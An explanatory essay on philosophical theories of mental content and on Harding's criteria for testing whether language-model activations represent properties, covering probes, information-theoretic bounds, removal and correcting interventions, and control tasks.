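# How theories of representational content are turned into tests on language models

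## What it is to represent something, and what can be measured in a language model

A representation is a physical thing that stands for something else and can be right or wrong about it. The ink marks "roses are red" are about flowers and their colour. A belief that today is Tuesday is about the day of the week, and is false on any other day. Philosophers call what a representation is about its content, and a theory of content is meant to explain what gives a representation its content. The explanation looks easy for ink marks, because people read them and broadly agree on what they mean. There is no reader inside the head to interpret nerve cells, so the content of a brain state, if it has any, must come from somewhere else. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, calls this the content question and acknowledges that it has no agreed answer.

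Researchers can now run experiments on the question using large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Such a model computes long lists of numbers as it turns a text into a prediction of a word, and researchers can read and change any of them. Since about 2018 they have used that access to argue that models represent grammar, the state of a board game, and the truth of a sentence. In 2023 the philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposed three criteria for judging such claims, with a test for each. Whether such a test succeeds depends on what it is to represent something, which philosophers had debated for decades before there were language models to test.

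### Vehicles and contents

Theories of representation usually start by distinguishing a vehicle from its content. The vehicle is the physical or numerical state that does the representing, and it has causes and effects. The content is what the vehicle represents, which is what makes the vehicle correct or incorrect. In a frog, the vehicle might be the firing of some cells behind the eye. In a language model, it is an activation (the list of numbers the model computes at one stage for one word) or some pattern within that list, and its content might be that the subject of the sentence is plural.

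Machine learning researchers often fail to distinguish the part of a model that represents something from what it represents. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point to the word "feature", which sometimes means a part of the model (a single unit, or a direction in the space of activations) and sometimes a property of the input (a curve, the Golden Gate Bridge, positive sentiment). The distinction matters because there are two separate questions to answer: which contents a model learns to represent (for instance, causal facts about the world or only facts about which words occur together), and which parts of the model carry those contents.

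A theory of content also has two jobs. It should explain what makes a state a representation at all, and what makes it represent one thing rather than another. When an experimenter trains a classifier to find grammatical number and it works, it is easy to forget that the experimenter had already picked a candidate answer to the second question by choosing the labels.

### Information, and the trouble with error

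Fred Dretske began from natural signs. Smoke carries information about fire, and the rings in a stump about the age of the tree. On his strict definition, a state of type R indicates that C holds only if C does hold and the probability of C, given R, is one, so long as certain background conditions are in place. More recent work tends to use a graded quantity, mutual information, which Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, defines as

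I(X, Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

where H(X) is the uncertainty about X, usually in bits, and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains on average for someone who knows Y. If the two variables are independent, the difference is zero.

A frog shoots out its tongue at anything small, dark and moving, which is usually a fly, but it also snaps at a black pellet rolled past it. Because pellets set off the same signal in the frog's visual system, the probability of a fly, given the signal, is less than one, so the signal does not carry the information that a fly is there. It carries the information that there is a fly or a pellet, which is true even when the frog snaps at a pellet. We would naturally say that the visual system made a mistake in that case, but the signal's content already includes pellets. Any other apparent error would be absorbed into the content in the same way.

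The best-known form of this difficulty is the disjunction problem, which Jerry Fodor posed in 1984. If a state occurs in response to A and occasionally to B, why say that it represents A and is sometimes wrong, rather than that it represents "A or B" and is always right?

Switching to the graded measure does not help. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hundred objects pass the frog. Fifty are small and dark, made up of forty-five flies and five pellets. The other fifty are large, and none is a fly or a pellet. The signal comes on for all the small dark objects and no others. It then carries 1 bit about whether the object is a fly-or-pellet and only about 0.76 bits about whether it is a fly. If we take the signal's content to be the property it carries the most information about, we get the disjunction "fly or pellet", because no property can share more information with a state than the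 property of being whatever triggers it.

One early reply, from Dennis Stampe, was to count only the causes that operate in normal conditions, such as good light and a clear view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* gives Fodor's objections. A state that only dogs trigger in good light might mean "dog", but it might equally mean "dog in good light". Even if it does mean "dog" in good light, we would still need a reason to think it means "dog" at dusk. Similarly, we would need a reason to think a model's activations mean the same thing on unusual input as they do on ordinary text.

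### Function as the source of right and wrong

By 1986 Dretske had changed his proposal to say that a state represents what it has the *function* of indicating. Things can fail to perform their functions. A damaged pineal gland, for example, still has the function of secreting melatonin. On the usual account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) sets out, an item's function is determined by its history. Its function is to do whatever earlier items of its type did that led to their being selected. The selection can be natural selection, though several authors also allow learning. Theories that base content on functions are called teleosemantic, and they disagree about where to look for the relevant function.

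Ruth Millikan looks mainly at the consumer, the system that receives a signal and acts on it. When a beaver slaps its tail on the water, nearby beavers dive. On Millikan's account, the slap means whatever had to be true for diving to serve its purpose on the past occasions when it did, namely that there was danger at that place and time. In the frog, the consumer is the machinery that catches prey. Its function is to feed the frog, so the signal means "frog food here, now" and is false when a pellet triggers it. Paul Pietroski thought this method could go badly wrong and invented the kimu to show it. Kimu are creatures with an inner state that red things trigger. They enjoy the state and climb a hill each dawn to get it, which happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley below. Selection favoured the state because hilltops are free of snorf, so by Millikan's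 method it means something like "fewer snorf this way", even though a kimu would walk up to a red flag in a crowd of snorf. Millikan accepts that the state has this meaning.

Karen Neander instead bases the signal's meaning on the system that produces it. The frog's visual pathways were selected for entering a certain state in response to small, dark, moving things. They cannot have been selected for responding to nutritional value, because they were never sensitive to it. So the signal means "something small, dark and moving", and a frog that snaps at a pellet has represented it correctly but was unlucky that it wasn't food. Frogs can still misrepresent things, as when frogs with damage to the thalamus try to catch an experimenter's hand, which is neither small nor fly-like.

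| Theory | What the frog's signal means | Healthy frog, pellet | Damaged frog, hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information alone | whatever sets the signal off | correct | correct |
| Neander (producer) | something small, dark and moving | correct | wrong |
| Millikan (consumer) | frog food | wrong | wrong |

Neander argues that her view fits how vision scientists explain perception, with surface features represented first and the deeper, useful properties later. That seems a good reason in the case of frogs, but what follows for a language model is less clear. Suppose some activation differs according to whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. On a consumer-based account, the activation represents whatever has to be true for the later stages of the model to pick the right verb, presumably that the subject is plural. On a producer-based account, it represents whatever the earlier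 stages came to respond to in training, which could be something cruder, such as a nearby noun ending in "-s". The two candidates agree on most sentences, so an experiment on typical sentences will not separate them.

### Structure and role

Robert Cummins, and after him Gerard O'Brien and Jon Opie, took maps as their model of representation. A map represents a town because the relations among its marks mirror the relations among the streets. For example, marks that are twice as far apart on paper correspond to places that are twice as far apart on the ground. To allow for error, Cummins distinguishes the content of a representation from its target, the thing it is aimed at on a given occasion. In an example from an older text of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, someone glimpses crumpled paper blowing along and sees it as a cat. The target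 is the paper and the content is "cat", so the two don't match. The standing objection is that, with enough freedom in choosing the relations, almost any collection of things mirrors almost any other of the same size, so a theorist has to add something about which correspondence counts.

Gilbert Harman and Ned Block held that a state's content is determined by its functional role, meaning what causes the state, which inferences it takes part in, and what it leads to. A symbol means "and" if a thinker infers P and infers Q from "P and Q", and infers "P and Q" from P and Q together. Harman included perception and action in the role, while Block kept the role inside the head and added a second component to connect it to the world. The view suits logical words well, but critics object that if every inference counts, two people who disagree about anything share no contents. The view also has trouble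 explaining error. If a state's role is just what the state is disposed to do, it can't have the role without the disposition, so it can't malfunction. Some functionalists reply by appealing to the state's *normal* role, which brings them close to teleosemantics.

### Shea's combination

Nicholas Shea's varitel semantics borrows from several of these. It starts with something a system achieves, which Shea calls a task function. As the philosopher Frances Egan sets out his definition, the system must produce the output robustly, meaning in response to a range of inputs and in a range of outside conditions. A plant that closes its flowers only when the temperature changes fails this condition, while one that also closes them when the light changes just about meets it. In addition, either the output must have been stabilised (by evolution, through learning, or by helping an organism to persist)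 or someone must have intentionally designed the system to produce it.

The next step is to look inside the system for components that stand in an exploitable relation to something in the environment. The relation can be a correlation, as in Dretske, or a structural correspondence, as in Cummins. A component represents the thing it is related to when that relation explains how the system performs its task. So correct representation explains why the system succeeds, and misrepresentation explains why it fails. Even a strong correlation does not determine content if it contributes nothing to the task.

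This theory fits a language model better than most older theories do, because it counts both learning and design as sources of function. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, note that a theory which grounds content solely in evolutionary history has difficulty accounting for content in any system without such a history. Examples include language models and Swampman, an accidental replica of a human being that philosophers use as a test case.

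Yetman thinks Shea ties representation too closely to success. Someone who follows a map of Toronto held the wrong way round will get lost every time, but it is still a map of Toronto, and it explains where they end up. Yetman's own account therefore requires only robust behaviour, successful or not. Shea could reply that past success fixes the function, however badly present use goes. The two accounts still disagree about a map that has never helped anyone.

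### Layers, probes and edits

A language model splits a text into words or pieces of words and turns each into a list of numbers. It then passes the lists through a series of layers. Each layer recomputes the list at every position using that list and the lists at other positions, so the list that began as a code for "keys" comes to carry information about the words around it. These lists are called activations. In the smaller version of BERT, a model Google released in 2018, there are twelve layers and each activation has 768 numbers.

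Models of the GPT family learn by predicting the next word. After "The keys to the cabinet", the model gives every item in its vocabulary a probability. The training procedure compares these probabilities with the word that actually followed and adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that govern its computations, to make that word more probable. BERT's training procedure instead selects about 15 per cent of the word pieces in a text, hides most of them behind a placeholder, and has the model predict the originals from the words on both sides. Neither procedure uses labels for subjects or plurals. Still, if a model predicts "are" after "The keys to the cabinet", despite the singular noun "cabinet" just before the verb, this suggests that it might keep track of the subject's number somewhere.

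To look for it, a researcher can train a probe, a small classifier that takes activations as input. Run a few thousand sentences through the model, save the activation h at a chosen layer and position for each, and attach the label "singular" or "plural" that counts as correct. Then fit a list of weights w and a constant b such that

w·h + b > 0

for the plurals and not for the singulars, and test the result on sentences that played no part in the fitting. If the probe does clearly better than guessing, the activations carry information about number. The model itself has not changed at all, and its later layers may make no use of that information.

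To test whether later layers use the information a probe finds, researchers intervene on the activation. They run the model on a sentence, stop at some layer, replace h with an altered list of numbers, and run the remaining layers. They might delete the information the probe was using, push the activation across the probe's boundary from plural to singular, or substitute the activation from another sentence. If the model now gives "is" a higher probability than "are", where before it did the reverse, later layers were using the numbers that were altered. Neuroscientists can do very little of this to a living brain with comparable precision. But even an exact change to the numbers can affect more than the intended property, because the same 768 numbers encode much more than whether the subject is singular or plural.

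### The loose word and the strict one

In machine learning, any activation counts as a "representation", whatever it does. A well-known 2015 review by Yann LeCun and colleagues used the term to describe the field itself, introducing deep learning as a family of representation-learning methods. The philosopher William Ramsey objected in 2017 that on this usage a representation is just any causal step between input and output, and that a representational theory of mind built on it becomes "an utterly vacuous outlook" (quoted in Yetman). Saying that a network uses representations would then mean only that something happens inside it between input and output.

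Ramsey is right about the loose usage, but not everyone who uses the word necessarily means so little by it. Williams and colleagues suggest that practitioners presumably chose it because they assumed that these states encode information the model exploits. An experiment could refute that assumption. In Yetman's strict sense, a state represents a property if it carries information about the property, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the property, and the state plays a causal part in the mechanism behind that behaviour. His map of Toronto also carries information about the ink available at the factory that printed it, but it doesn't represent the ink, because he doesn't use the map for anything to do with ink.

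Landau and Keren accept the loose sense as engineering vocabulary, but they object when people move from it to the strict sense. Their main example is the "Platonic representation hypothesis" of 2024. Minyoung Huh and colleagues had compared how different models arrange the same inputs, checking whether pairs that are close together in one model's activations are also close together in another's. The agreement grew as models got larger and better, even between models of text and models of images, and Huh and colleagues proposed that the models were converging on the structure of a single underlying reality. Landau and Keren answer that this agreement is still only covariation, so the disjunction problem applies to it in full. The fact that two models arrange their inputs alike doesn't determine what either arrangement is about. They also cite a 2026 follow-up by Gröger and colleagues, who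 showed that larger models offer more chances for spurious correlation and found that much of the reported agreement disappeared when they corrected for this.

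## Harding's three criteria and the tests she proposes

Even if a model's activations vary with some property of the text, the model may not use that property, and it may make no sense to call an activation wrong about it. Harding (2023) proposed tests for use and misrepresentation in a preprint, *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, then revised the paper for the British Journal for the Philosophy of Science, partly in response to referees. The main definitions are the same in both versions, but the revision adds a condition to the tests of use and misrepresentation and is more specific about which probes should count.

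Harding starts with how people explain what models do. In one invented example, GPT-3 is given the sentence "The doctor told the patient she was unwell" and answers that the patient was unwell. With "he" in place of "she", it answers that the doctor was. We might guess that GPT-3 represents the doctor as male. Harding argues that nobody can check this guess without first saying what would make it true. She doesn't claim that the guess is right, and her argument doesn't assume that language models represent linguistic properties at all.

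### The criteria

Harding splits a model in two at the layer under study. The layers up to that point turn an input s into an activation h(s). The layers after it, which she calls the downstream system, turn the activation into an output. The model performs a task, which is a set of inputs with a measure of how good each output is. Each input also has a gold label, which is the value the experimenter counts as correct for a given property (for instance "plural", if the property is the subject's grammatical number).

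She then suggests that a model's activations represent a property if they meet three criteria:

- The information criterion: the activations, taken across the whole task, carry information about the property.
- The use criterion: the model uses that information to perform the task.
- The misrepresentation criterion: it is possible, at least in principle, for the activation on some input to represent the property wrongly.

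Harding takes three conditions on representation that many philosophers already accept and looks for a way to test them. All three have a counterpart in Shea's theory, but Shea has to work out a system's task from its history or design, whereas Harding stipulates it. This lets her set aside the grounding problem, which is whether a model's states can be about the world independently of how people interpret its text. She adds that solving this problem would not be enough, because we could know that models represent the world without knowing which features of it they represent.

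### What a successful probe shows

An experimenter shows that the information criterion holds by training a successful probe. The probe gives each label a probability, and Harding counts it as successful if its average loss on new inputs is below some threshold. The loss is high when the probe gives the gold label a low probability, and a low average loss guarantees a certain amount of mutual information between the activations and the property. Success on new inputs also suggests that the correlation follows some general pattern. Harding takes this to satisfy Shea's condition that the correlation be exploitable.

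The tests of use and misrepresentation concern single activations, and here there is a complication. A single activation can't carry mutual information about anything, because mutual information measures how two quantities vary together and one fixed list of numbers does not vary. Harding therefore measures the information in an activation relative to a particular probe g, as the negative entropy of the probe's output:

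information in h(s), relative to g = −H(g(h(s)))

The activation carries the least information relative to the probe when the probe gives every label the same probability, because the probe's entropy is then highest. The activation carries the most when the probe puts all its probability on one label, whether or not that label is correct.

### Removing information as a test of use

Harding's test of use is counterfactual. Suppose we edit an activation so that it carries less information about a property, as the downstream system decodes it, but otherwise leave it unchanged. If the output then gets worse, the model was using that information on that input. This kind of edit is a removal intervention (Harding's word is "ablate").

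The hard part is "as the downstream system decodes it". We know every multiplication that the later layers carry out, but this tells us very little about what they do with a property such as part of speech. If they consisted of a probe followed by some further computation on the probe's output, we could edit that output directly. They have no such tidy structure, and they process many properties at once. Harding's solution is to use probes as proxies for the ways in which the downstream system might decode the property. An edit a removes information about the property only if

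H(g(a(h(s)))) > H(g(h(s)))

for every successful probe g that is a plausible proxy.

It has to be every one because an edit could otherwise miss information the model uses. Suppose an activation encodes number twice, in two separate groups of its 768 values, and our probe reads only one group. If we scramble that group, the probe's output will go to fifty-fifty, but the later layers can still get the number from the other group. The model's output won't change, and we would wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use number.

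Harding leaves open which probes are plausible proxies because the answer depends on facts about particular downstream systems that theory and experiment have not yet established. In the preprint she suggested that proxies should be linear if the downstream system is linear, and that they should be the simplest probes for their level of success. In the revision she gives two constraints, which she says further evidence could overturn. First, proxies should be linear, since there is some evidence that even highly non-linear systems read off properties linearly. Second, a probe does not count as a plausible proxy if a smaller one of the same kind does at least as well.

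Harding leaves open which probes count as plausible proxies, and a verdict about use can depend on the answer. She notes that after the best-known removal algorithm has stopped linear probes from recovering a property, a non-linear probe can still recover it. If that non-linear probe is a plausible proxy, the edit was not a removal intervention, and an unchanged output is no evidence either way about use. In practice, she recommends training several successful probes for each property and treating them as a sample from the full set. This takes little extra compute, since the language model doesn't have to run again for each new probe.

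In Harding's account, probes also have a separate role, which is to locate information. Editing every layer for every property would take too long, so experimenters need a way to choose layers. A probe of limited power often succeeds only at a run of layers in the middle of a model, which suggests that the property is easiest to extract there. But a probe that locates information well may be a poor proxy for the downstream system. We might use a small linear probe to pick a layer while believing that later layers extract the property non-linearly. Harding thinks the literature on choosing probes has confused these two roles. For instance, when researchers reject probes that merely memorise their training examples, she takes them to be narrowing the set of proxies, on the assumption that the downstream system does not work by memorising either.

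### Leaving the rest of the activation alone

Harding gives an example of an edit that damages more than its target. In the sentence "The man with the children waves at us", with the verb hidden, BERT correctly prefers "waves" to "wave". We suspect that it represents each noun's number (singular or plural), so we remove that information, and BERT then gives the two verbs roughly equal probability, as we predicted. But without our knowing, the edit has also scrambled the information about how the words depend on one another. BERT may have gone wrong because it lacked that information, so we have learned little about number.

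Harding's control condition is meant to prevent such false positives. For every other property Y, and every successful proxy g for Y, the edit must satisfy

D(g(h(s)) ‖ g(a(h(s)))) ≈ 0

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. In other words, the edit should leave the probes for all other properties where they were. A removal intervention has to meet this condition as well as raising the entropy for the property it targets.

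Experimenters can't train probes for every other property, so Harding advises them to control for those that appear in some plausible explanation of the model's behaviour. When in doubt, they should include a control, since an unnecessary one does no harm. They can also choose the smallest edit that works and compare its side effects with those of random edits of the same size. If two properties tend to occur together, it helps to run the test on sentences where one occurs without the other.

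Her own suggestion is to build the control condition into the search for an edit. Some researchers already edit activations by small steps, each of which lowers a probe's loss for some chosen label. Harding would add a penalty for disturbing other probes, so that each step lowers

(loss on the target for Z) + Σ λ_Y · (loss of the probe for Y, relative to its output before the edit)

where Z is the property to change and each λ_Y says how much we care about preserving Y. With the gold label as the target, the procedure corrects the activation. With equal probability on every label as the target, it removes information instead, which as far as Harding knew nobody had tried.

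A simpler method is to replace the activation with one from a second sentence that differs from the first only in the property of interest. Harding worries that such pairs are hard to find outside toy settings. She also worries that the method assumes the model represents the second sentence correctly, which may be what the experiment is meant to test.

### When a worse output is evidence

In the preprint, any loss of performance after a removal intervention was enough to show use. The revision requires the output to get worse "in an expected way", a condition that Harding credits to a referee. For example, suppose a model has to continue "the man with the children", and before the intervention it gives "is" a probability of 99 per cent and "are" 1 per cent. If both are at 50 per cent afterwards, this is evidence that the model was using grammatical number. If the model instead gives "was"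 99 per cent and "were" 1 per cent, its output may be worse by the task's measure, but it still favours the singular verb.

This is a clear improvement, but it leaves the experimenter some latitude. Harding suggests that when an output gets worse in an unexpected way, the edit has probably broken the control condition. That's often a sensible diagnosis. If the model does worse on sentences where number is irrelevant, for example, the edit has probably disturbed something else. But the same reasoning lets the experimenter blame any awkward result on the edit rather than on the claim about representation, so the experimenter should state what results they expect, and on which inputs, before making the edit.

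The effect of an edit also depends on which layer we change. If we edit an early layer, later ones may compensate for the damage, or the edit may push the activation so far outside its usual range that the output goes wrong for reasons unrelated to what the activation represents. Harding suggests translating each later layer's activations into word predictions and checking how the edit changes those predictions from layer to layer.

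### Correcting an error: the case of "waltzes"

Harding tests for misrepresentation with a different kind of edit, a counterfactual intervention (her "modify"), which moves all the proxies for a property closer to a chosen label while meeting the control condition. If the chosen label is the gold label, the edit is a correcting intervention. On Harding's definition, an activation misrepresents a property if and only if a correcting intervention improves the output. The revision again adds that it must do so in an expected way.

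Her example is a version of BERT that has had extra training to judge whether sentences are grammatical. We are to imagine that it wrongly rejects this one:

John danced waltzes across the room.

Suppose someone explains BERT's error by suggesting that it represented "waltzes" as a verb, as in "she waltzes", when the word is a noun in this sentence. To test this, we make a correcting intervention on the activation at some layer, with "noun" as the target. If BERT then gives a higher probability to the sentence being grammatical, the explanation remains possible for that layer. If not, that layer's activation did not misrepresent the word.

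Suppose, for example, that there are only two labels and that every proxy gives "verb" a probability of 0.8 and "noun" 0.2. The entropy of that output is 0.72 bits. A removal intervention that leaves the proxies at 0.5 for each label raises it to 1 bit, the maximum for two labels. For a correcting intervention, the relevant measure is the divergence from the gold label. When the gold label is certain, this is log₂(1/p), where p is the probability that the proxy gives that label. If the gold label is "noun", the divergence before the edit is log₂(1/0.2), or 2.32 bits. A correction that raises "noun" to 0.7 cuts it to 0.51 bits.

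Misrepresenting a property is different from failing to represent it. If BERT's activations carried no information about part of speech on any sentence, they could not misrepresent the part of speech of "waltzes". Misrepresentation requires the proxies to be reliable across the task but incorrect for this word.

Harding acknowledges that not every theory of content will accept the verdict. An activation might cause later layers to produce a wrong output because something went wrong in the earlier layers, or because the earlier layers worked as usual on an unusual sentence. Neander would probably not count the second case as misrepresentation, for the same reason she does not think a healthy frog misrepresents a pellet. A correcting intervention could improve the output in both cases, so Harding's test would count both as errors. This puts the test closer to Millikan's theory, which focuses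 on what the consumer needs, though Harding intends her framework to suit both kinds of theory.

The test also goes further than the criterion. The criterion requires only that misrepresentation be possible, while a correcting intervention is meant to find a case where it has happened. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), which Harding wrote with Atticus Geiger and Thomas Icard, illustrates the possibility more directly. In its example, one variable in a computation records whether two faces have the same expression. Both faces are smiling, but someone sets the variable to "different", and the output is wrong. This planted error shows that the variable can be wrong, but it doesn't explain any mistake the system makes by itself, which is what we wanted to know about "waltzes".

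### Where the tests of use and misrepresentation conflict

Removing information from an activation may help when the activation is wrong. Before the intervention, the proxies favour "verb" for "waltzes", and BERT rejects the sentence. A removal intervention makes them favour "verb" less strongly, so BERT may well be more likely to accept the sentence. If it is, the output has improved, so by Harding's definition BERT was not using the part-of-speech information on this input. This contradicts the explanation of BERT's mistake, which was that BERT used this information and the information was wrong.

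The same edit can even count as both a removal and a correction:

| Proxies after the edit | Entropy (bits) | Divergence from "noun" (bits) | Removal? | Correction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| verb 0.8, noun 0.2 (no edit) | 0.72 | 2.32 | – | – |
| verb 0.5, noun 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | yes | yes |
| verb 0.3, noun 0.7 | 0.88 | 0.51 | yes | yes |
| verb 0.1, noun 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.15 | no | yes |

With two labels, this overlap is unavoidable. Let p be the probability that a proxy gives the gold label, and suppose p is below one half. The entropy goes up only if the new probability is between p and 1 − p, which is higher than p, so the divergence from the gold label goes down. If all the proxies favour the wrong label, every removal intervention is therefore also a correcting intervention, and a single edit can't make the output both better and worse. With more labels, the overlap is only partial. If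 the gold label is "noun", an edit could move the proxies from "verb" towards "adjective" and lower "noun" from 0.2 to 0.1, which would raise the entropy and make the error worse.

The trouble arises because Harding measures information by a probe's confidence, whether or not the probe is right. Her revision, again prompted by a referee, avoids most of the problem by advising researchers to test use on inputs where the model succeeds and misrepresentation on inputs where it fails. This fits the use criterion as she first states it, which is about the activations across a whole task. On that reading, we learn from BERT's successes that it uses part of speech, then ask whether representing the wrong part of speech explains a particular failure. This requires assuming that the later layers process the activation for "waltzes" as they process the others. The formal definition of use still applies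 input by input, so taken literally it gives the wrong answer here.

One repair would be to count any expected change in the output, whether better or worse, as evidence of use. But removing information could also help in cases of what *Use and usability* (2026) calls "misuse", where a system acts badly on good information. For example, someone wearing prism glasses reaches to one side of an object, although their visual system still carries usable information about where it is. If a model misused a correct activation in this way, removing the information might improve the output, but a correcting intervention would have little to correct. Running both edits on the same failure could therefore help distinguish misuse from misrepresentation. If both edits help, misrepresentation is the better explanation, and if only removal helps, misuse is.

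### What Harding does not claim

Harding describes her criteria as building blocks for a theory of representation, not as necessary and sufficient conditions. She allows that language model researchers could treat them as roughly necessary and sufficient in practice. Some have done so. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability (2025)* paraphrases the criteria and calls any pattern of activations that meets all three a representation.

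She also says that the criteria do little to make content determinate. A property enters the tests only through its gold labels, so the tests can't distinguish two properties that give the same label to every input in the task. In a world without pellets, they would give the same result for "fly" as for "fly or pellet". The control condition doesn't help when two properties are merely very close, either. Suppose a new property matches part of speech on all but one sentence in a large task. Probes for the two would be almost identical, and no edit could change the output of one set without changing the other's. Taken literally, a condition on *all* other properties would therefore rule out every removal intervention. Harding expects experimenters to relax it, and accepts that where they can't separate two correlated properties, there may be no fact about which one the activations represent.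 The experimenters' choice of controls therefore partly determines what the content is.

Yetman objects that Harding ties representation to a single task. A person's map of Toronto should help explain how they get between any two points in the city, not just from Union Station to the Eaton Centre. He grants that this is not a serious fault in a framework for particular experiments. Tying representation to one task limits what one experiment can establish, but researchers can repeat the tests on other tasks, and a property that passed on many of them would come close to what Yetman wants.

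In the preprint, Harding said that whether something counts as a representation is a matter of degree, because experiments can only approximate her conditions. In the revision, she says instead that an experiment can give more or less support to the claim that something is a representation. The revision seems better, since a badly controlled experiment is a reason to doubt the result, not to think that the model only half represents the property.

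### Millière's reading of the evidence

In *Language Models as Models of Language*, Millière (2024) applies Harding's framework to existing experiments on grammar. He takes a successful probe as evidence of information, a drop in performance after removal as evidence of use, and a gain after correction as evidence of misrepresentation. He concludes that these studies provide "preliminary evidence" that language models represent syntactic features.

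The evidence Millière describes is preliminary. The study that corrected the model's errors used an LSTM, an older type of network that reads a sentence one word at a time, while the study that erased grammatical number used BERT, so together they don't show that one set of activations passes both tests. Millière's summary of the three conditions also leaves out the control condition, and without it a drop in performance could be due to the edit disturbing some other property.

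## Probing for grammar as a test of information

Harding's information criterion is the easiest of the three to test, and researchers had been testing it on grammar for years before she stated it. A common property to test for is part of speech, such as noun, verb or adjective. "Love" is a noun in "love is blind" and a verb in "they love it". A probe that receives only the activation for "love" can label both correctly only if that activation carries information about the surrounding words.

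In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), Hewitt and Liang ran a typical experiment. They used ELMo, a 2018 model that reads each sentence in both directions, and the Penn Treebank, a collection of English sentences with grammatical labels. For each word, the probe took ELMo's activation and gave a probability to each of 45 part-of-speech tags. After training on 39,832 sentences, a linear probe chose the right tag for 97.2 per cent of the words in other sentences. Hewitt and Liang also trained probes to find the word that each word depends on syntactically (for the first "the" in "the keys to the cabinet", this is "keys"). A simple probe was right 89.0 per cent of the time, and a small neural network 92.3 per cent.

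### From a probe's loss to bits of information

Accuracy is easy to understand but doesn't measure information, and a probe's loss comes closer to doing so. If a probe assigns probability p to a word's correct label, its loss on that word is −log₂ p bits, so the loss is 1 bit when p is 0.5 and about 0.3 bits when p is 0.81. The average over new words is the probe's cross-entropy loss.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, show how this average sets a minimum for the mutual information. If Z is the property and h the activation, then

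average loss = H(Z|h) + average D(true ‖ probe)

The first term is the uncertainty about Z that would remain for a perfect decoder of h. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true probabilities of the labels, given h, and the probe's. A divergence is never negative, so the average loss is at least H(Z|h). Mutual information is H(Z) − H(Z|h), and therefore

I(Z; h) ≥ H(Z) − average loss

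Suppose half the sentences in a task have singular subjects and half have plural ones. The entropy of grammatical number, H(Z), is then 1 bit, so a probe with a loss of 0.3 bits shows that the activations carry at least 0.7 bits about number. If a perfect decoder would have a loss of 0.1 bits, the activations carry 0.9 bits, and the remaining 0.2 bits of the probe's loss come from its own shortcomings.

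The same loss establishes much less information when the labels are unbalanced. If 90 per cent of the subjects are singular, H(Z) is only 0.47 bits, so a loss of 0.3 bits establishes only 0.17 bits of information. The bound can also be far below the true amount. With balanced labels, a probe that always gives the right label a probability of 0.6 never picks the wrong one, so the activations must carry the full 1 bit. But its loss is 0.74 bits, so the bound is only 0.26 bits. A probe that fails altogether does not show that the information is absent, because a better one might succeed.

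For this reason, Pimentel and colleagues recommend using the best-performing probe, however complex, since it gives the tightest bound. They trained 50 neural networks for each estimate and kept the best. On English text with 16 part-of-speech tags, H(Z) was 3.61 bits and the loss on a multilingual version of BERT was 0.23, so BERT's activations carried at least 3.38 bits. Their baseline was fastText, which gives each word the same list of numbers in every sentence, and the loss on it was 0.39 bits. Most of the information about part of speech therefore came from the word itself, and BERT's use of context raised the estimate by only 4.4 per cent of H(Z).

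### The raw text already carries the information

Pimentel and colleagues then raise a more serious difficulty. According to a theorem called the data-processing inequality, no computation on X can increase the information that X carries about something else:

I(Z; f(X)) ≤ I(Z; X)

A model computes its activations from a sentence, so the activations cannot carry more information about the sentence's grammar than the sentence does. They probably carry just as much. Pimentel and colleagues assume that no two words in context ever produce exactly the same activation, which is a mild assumption given how many values an activation can take. Under this assumption, someone could in principle compute the sentence from the activations. By the same reasoning, the sentence then carries no more information about its grammar than the activations do, so the two amounts are equal.

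If the information criterion only requires high mutual information, a plain text file passes it, and so does every layer that represents different sentences differently. An untrained network with random weights would generally pass too. This also affects claims about where in a model grammar is found. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (Davies and Khakzar, 2024) describes the "pipeline hypothesis" that BERT recognises surface features first, then syntax, then meaning. The evidence for it is how probe accuracies vary across successive layers, but on this argument that variation can't reflect differences in mutual information.

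The argument assumes a perfect decoder, and real probes are far from perfect. In theory, BERT's activations can't carry less information than fastText's fixed lists, because each activation determines which word it came from. But in six of the eleven languages that Pimentel and colleagues tested, the estimate for BERT was slightly lower than for fastText. They attribute this to the difficulty of training probes on limited data. Real probes therefore also measure how easily a particular kind of decoder can extract the property from limited examples. Pimentel and colleagues call this "ease of extraction" and accept that it may be what many researchers had in mind. They don't attempt to define it properly, but urge future work to do so.

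### Random labels as a control

Hewitt and Liang had already proposed one way to separate what a probe learns from what the activations make easy to extract. In their control task, each word in the vocabulary gets a random tag that stays the same in every sentence, so "love" might always be tagged as a preposition. Because the tags are unrelated to grammar, a probe can succeed only by identifying each word and memorising its tag. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task (the term has a different meaning in work on interventions).

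The linear probe got 97.2 per cent on the real tags and 71.2 per cent on the random ones, a gap of 26.0 points. A neural network with one hidden layer of 1,000 units got 97.3 and 92.8 per cent, a gap of only 4.5 points. The two probes were almost equally accurate on the real tags, but the larger one could learn almost any assignment of tags to words. Cutting its hidden layer to 10 units widened the gap to 16.6 points and lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points.

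The control also complicates the comparison of layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but the second layer had the wider gap, at 31.4 points. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe may do better on the first layer because words are easier to identify there, which helps it guess the tag, and not because that layer represents part of speech better. Results from an untrained network running on ELMo's word-level inputs support this. The linear probe reached 96.3 per cent on that network, almost the same as on ELMo's second layer, but the gap was only 20.6 points.

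Pimentel and colleagues object that this penalises memorisation, even though knowing a language includes having memorised its words. They also point out that a lookup table with no learned parameters would solve the control task as well as any probe, so preferring a wide gap amounts to preferring probes that are bad at looking things up. Both points seem right if the aim is to estimate mutual information. But someone who wants to know whether part of speech is easy to extract from ELMo's representations has good reason to worry about a probe that learns the task itself.

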